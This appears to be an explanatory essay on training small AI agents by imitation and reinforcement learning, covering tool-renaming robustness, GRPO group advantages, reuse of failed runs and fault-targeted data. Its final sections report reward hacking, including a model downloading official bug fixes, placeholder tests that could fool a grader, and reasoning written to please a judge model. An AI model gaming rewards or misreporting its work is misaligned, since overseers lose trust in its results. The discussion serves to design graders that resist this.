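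Imitation can help even more on a single kind of task. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their filtered shopping runs. The model then found a product that met all the user's conditions on 42.7% of problems kept out of training, compared with a published score of 18.0% without this training. However, the researchers also added three helper tools to the benchmark, including one that checks a product's attributes, so the tools may account for part of the improvement. Two of the three researchers work for the company that runs the competition. An earlier recipe using artificial data reached almost the same score (43.6%).

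*ZGCM-1* reports that training only on agent data made the model interact with its tools less reliably. Mixing agent data with general examples, such as questions, mathematics and ordinary instructions, throughout fine-tuning worked better than training on the general examples first and the agent data afterwards. The paper explains that an agent relies on general skills, such as following precise instructions, which it can lose in narrow training. It gives no scores for these comparisons. Agent runs made up only 3.5% of the 4.9 million examples in the final mixture, although each run is much longer than a typical question and answer.

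Imitation helped the finished model more on some tasks than on others. The model answered 63% of the questions in a web research benchmark. It also found a particular function inside a compiled program in 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 6 for Qwen3-8B. But the best version the developers tested fixed only 2 of 50 software bugs and completed 2 of 89 terminal tasks, although they had prepared about 60,000 software trajectories.

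Half of those trajectories came from agents that couldn't run the code, so they offered no practice at reading test results. The software runs also used a dedicated editing tool, while the bug-fixing test provided only a command line. Either difference may have contributed to the low score, but neither has been tested separately.

### Does the model learn the task or the tool names?

A model trained by imitation may do well because it has learned what the tools do, or because it has memorized which words to write. To distinguish these explanations, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They replaced each name with a synonym in one version, such as `press` for `click`, and with meaningless symbols in the other. The tools worked as before, and the model still received a full description of each one.

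Renaming sharply lowered the scores of some older models. AgentLM-14b, built on Llama 2, scored 61.2 on an online shopping test with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had not been trained on these runs, did slightly better with the new names than with the old ones, so the renaming itself hadn't made the task harder.

Newer models' performance dropped less, but not on every task. The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after training on recorded runs from a collection of agent environments. The new-name columns average the results from the two renamed versions.

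| Task | Before training, original names | Before training, new names | After training, original names | After training, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 11 | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60 | 53 | 86 | 63 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46 | 50 | 51 | 37 |
| Wordle (word game) | 88 | 92 | 20 | 8 |

With the new names, the model kept almost all of its gain in shopping but less than half in science experiments. The household tasks are the most worrying case for anyone who relies on ordinary benchmarks. Training appeared to raise the score by five points, but with the new names the trained model scored 13 points lower than the untrained one.

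The Wordle result is a different problem, because Qwen3-14B's score fell from 100 to 32 after training even with the original names. Training a model to imitate recorded runs can therefore badly damage an ability it already had.

The trained models often kept using the old names after the environment had rejected them. In a shopping run, one continued to write `click` although the error message listed `press` as a valid action. This matters for home use because people attach their own tools and choose their own harness, so the names a model trained on may never appear.

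More training sometimes reduces the problem. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over another set of runs and tested it after each pass. On database tasks, early passes raised the score with the original tool names but lowered it with new ones, and later passes recovered much of the loss. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. A developer who picks the version with the best ordinary score may choose a brittle one, so it makes sense to test each version with renamed tools too.

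The researchers suggest splitting complicated runs into simpler ones that each focus on a single tool. They didn't test this, and short runs give no practice at long tasks. More varied data might also help. *Youtu-LLM* recorded coding runs in several harnesses so that the model wouldn't depend on one set of tools.

Yandex found a similar problem in ordinary question answering. Its training data often included people's birth and death dates in answers about their age. If an example in the prompt contained dates, the model also gave dates when asked the age of someone who had died. Rewriting the training examples in varied styles removed the effect in the cases the team tested. This supports varying the data, but it isn't evidence about tool names.

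### Learning from the model's own attempts

Imitation shows the model what a stronger agent did. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and a program scores the outcome. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
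```

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

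In the basic method, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt contained a pointless search, the model becomes more likely to repeat that search. Over many groups this should average out, if pointless searches are no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although the attempts may have taken hours.

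This is a serious obstacle for small models on long tasks. The table below uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, that a task takes 50 steps and that one wrong step ruins it. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success and one failure.

| Success rate per step (%) | Success rate per task (%) | Groups the model can learn from (%) |
|---|---|---|
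| 99 | 61 | 98 |
| 95 | 8 | 47 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 85 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

A model that gets 90% of its steps right would need about 25 groups, or 200 attempts at a 50-step task, to get one useful comparison. If it first imitated good examples and reached 95%, almost half the groups would be useful. Shortening the task to 10 steps would make 97% of the groups useful, even at 90% per step. Real agents can repair some errors, so the exact numbers will differ, but a weak model needs examples or easier tasks before it can learn from hard ones.

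*ZGCM-1* discards and replaces groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. It also removes problems that the model already solves most of the time. These steps avoid wasted updates, but they can't help the model learn a task it never succeeds at.

Imitation can prepare a model to learn from comparing attempts. After imitation training, Bansal and colleagues found that the shopping model succeeded on 34.8% of single attempts, but solved 53.3% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Comparing attempts helps most on problems like these, which the model can solve but not reliably. The earlier recipe with artificial data reached 48.7% when reinforcement learning followed imitation, five points more than with imitation alone.

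A teacher model can also guide a student model that never succeeds. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own reply, and a stronger teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given the next token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can learn from every token, even in a failed reply, and the corrections cover mistakes it actually makes. In *NeoHorse-1*, however, the student writes only one reply from each recorded starting point, so it gets no practice at dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes over many steps.

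### What failed runs can add

Most filters discard failed runs, although parts of those runs may be sound. *Youtu-LLM* reuses failed coding runs by cutting them off at the first important edit or test and generating a new action there. It stops after that action to avoid spreading an unchecked error. When a research run ends with a wrong answer, it adds a step-by-step explanation of what went wrong, so that the run isn't presented to the model as a good example.

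They also made some tasks harder by hiding certain sources or the top search results, which often led to longer runs. They removed some of the tools from a small share of the general tool examples. The overall scores don't show how much these methods contributed.

Two other methods train recovery directly. PALADIN, the source of the large gain in recovery that Kraishan cites, trains on runs in which tools fail and the agent recovers. *Fission-GRPO* (2026) works during reinforcement learning, adding feedback about the error to a failed attempt and using the result as a new training problem. The model therefore practises recovering from its own errors, which may differ from those of a stronger model.

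### Matching the data to the fault

Most results so far come from training on broad mixtures of agent data, but to correct one fault, a developer needs tasks in which that fault lowers the score. The table lists data that would help correct specific faults and how much evidence supports it.

| Fault | Data | Evidence of a gain in small models |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or needless calls | Pairs of similar tasks, only one of which needs a tool | Shown for the choice of reply, with a side effect |
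| Early stopping and lazy interpretation | Tasks that count only if the work is complete | Proposed |
| Bad handling of failed calls | Runs with injected errors | Reported for errors with a message, not for plausible wrong results |
| Dependence on one harness | Varied tool names, formats and harnesses | The weakness is shown, the remedy proposed |
| Forgotten constraints | Long tasks with a rule that a program checks at the end | Proposed |

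To address skipped calls, each pair should contain two similar-looking tasks, only one of which needs a tool. "What is in test.txt?" needs one, while "Would a file called test.txt normally contain plain text?" doesn't. If every question with a file name required a call, the model could learn to call a tool whenever it saw a file name, without considering whether it needed the file. The training by Ross and colleagues comes closest to this. It improved two small models' choice of reply, but learning by imitation also made both miss more necessary calls.

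Whether a task needs a tool also depends on the model. A large teacher may correctly answer a question from memory, and a small student that imitates it will learn to answer such questions even when it lacks the knowledge. The developer should therefore first test the student without tools and label the tasks by its results, as Cheng and colleagues did in their measurements.

To discourage early stopping, training should reward only finished work. In the unit-test example, the agent would be rewarded only if all four gaps contained real tests and the whole suite passed. Partial credit would give a weak model more to learn from, since eight incomplete attempts would no longer all score zero. But it would also reward a run that filled three gaps and stopped, if the other attempts filled only two. Starting with a single gap and adding more as the model improves would avoid this, but would require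 preparing more tasks.

The grader also has to detect fake work, or a model could earn the full reward by writing four placeholder tests. The grader can do this by breaking the code on purpose and checking that the new tests fail. It should also compare the agent's final message with the record, or the model may learn to finish the work without learning to report it honestly.

Recorded examples can also show an agent persisting with a task. *Youtu-LLM* found that agents doing research tasks often stopped searching too soon because they wrongly thought they had enough material. The paper had the agent summarize what it had found and reconsider each section before writing its report, then used the resulting runs as training data. This data targets early stopping, but the paper's benchmarks don't measure whether the trained model is less likely to stop early.

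Training data for failed calls has to include injected errors that require different responses. If every error is temporary, the model can get the full reward by always retrying, which is what Llama 3.1 8B already does. Some errors should require the model to correct the call. Others should make the task impossible, and the model should be rewarded for reporting that honestly. Plausible but wrong values are harder to include, because the model can't be expected to detect them without a second source or a rule that the value breaks. Training on such cases could also make a model check every result, which takes time on a slow machine.

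Training on varied harnesses is consistent with the finding that training examples should match the environment in use, as long as the developer varies only what home users will vary. The chat template comes with the model and should stay the same in training and use. Tool names, descriptions, error messages and the harness's instructions differ from one home to the next, so the training data should include many versions of them. The developer can keep one harness out of training and test the model on it.

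To teach a model to respect lasting constraints, a task might begin with an instruction not to change a program's public interface and then require forty steps of editing. An automated check would then compare the interface with the original and give no reward if it had changed. The constraints need as much variety as the tools, because small models in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask first, but the habit carried over poorly to new tools. The higher τ²-bench scores in *NeoHorse-1* are mildly encouraging because that benchmark requires the agent to follow a written policy, but it also tests many other skills.

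An agent can find shortcuts to any automatic reward, as the Qwen team's model did when it downloaded the official bug fixes, and a stronger agent will find more of them. The shopping competition pays people for high scores, so its organizers had to defend it against cheating from the start. They reject programs with built-in answers. Fixed rules score each result, and a separate judging model rates the reasoning behind it. The organizers also group reworded versions of the same problem, so that no version of a training problem appears in the test. The judging model can make mistakes, and if its verdict becomes part of the reward, a model can learn to write reasoning that the judge rates highly.
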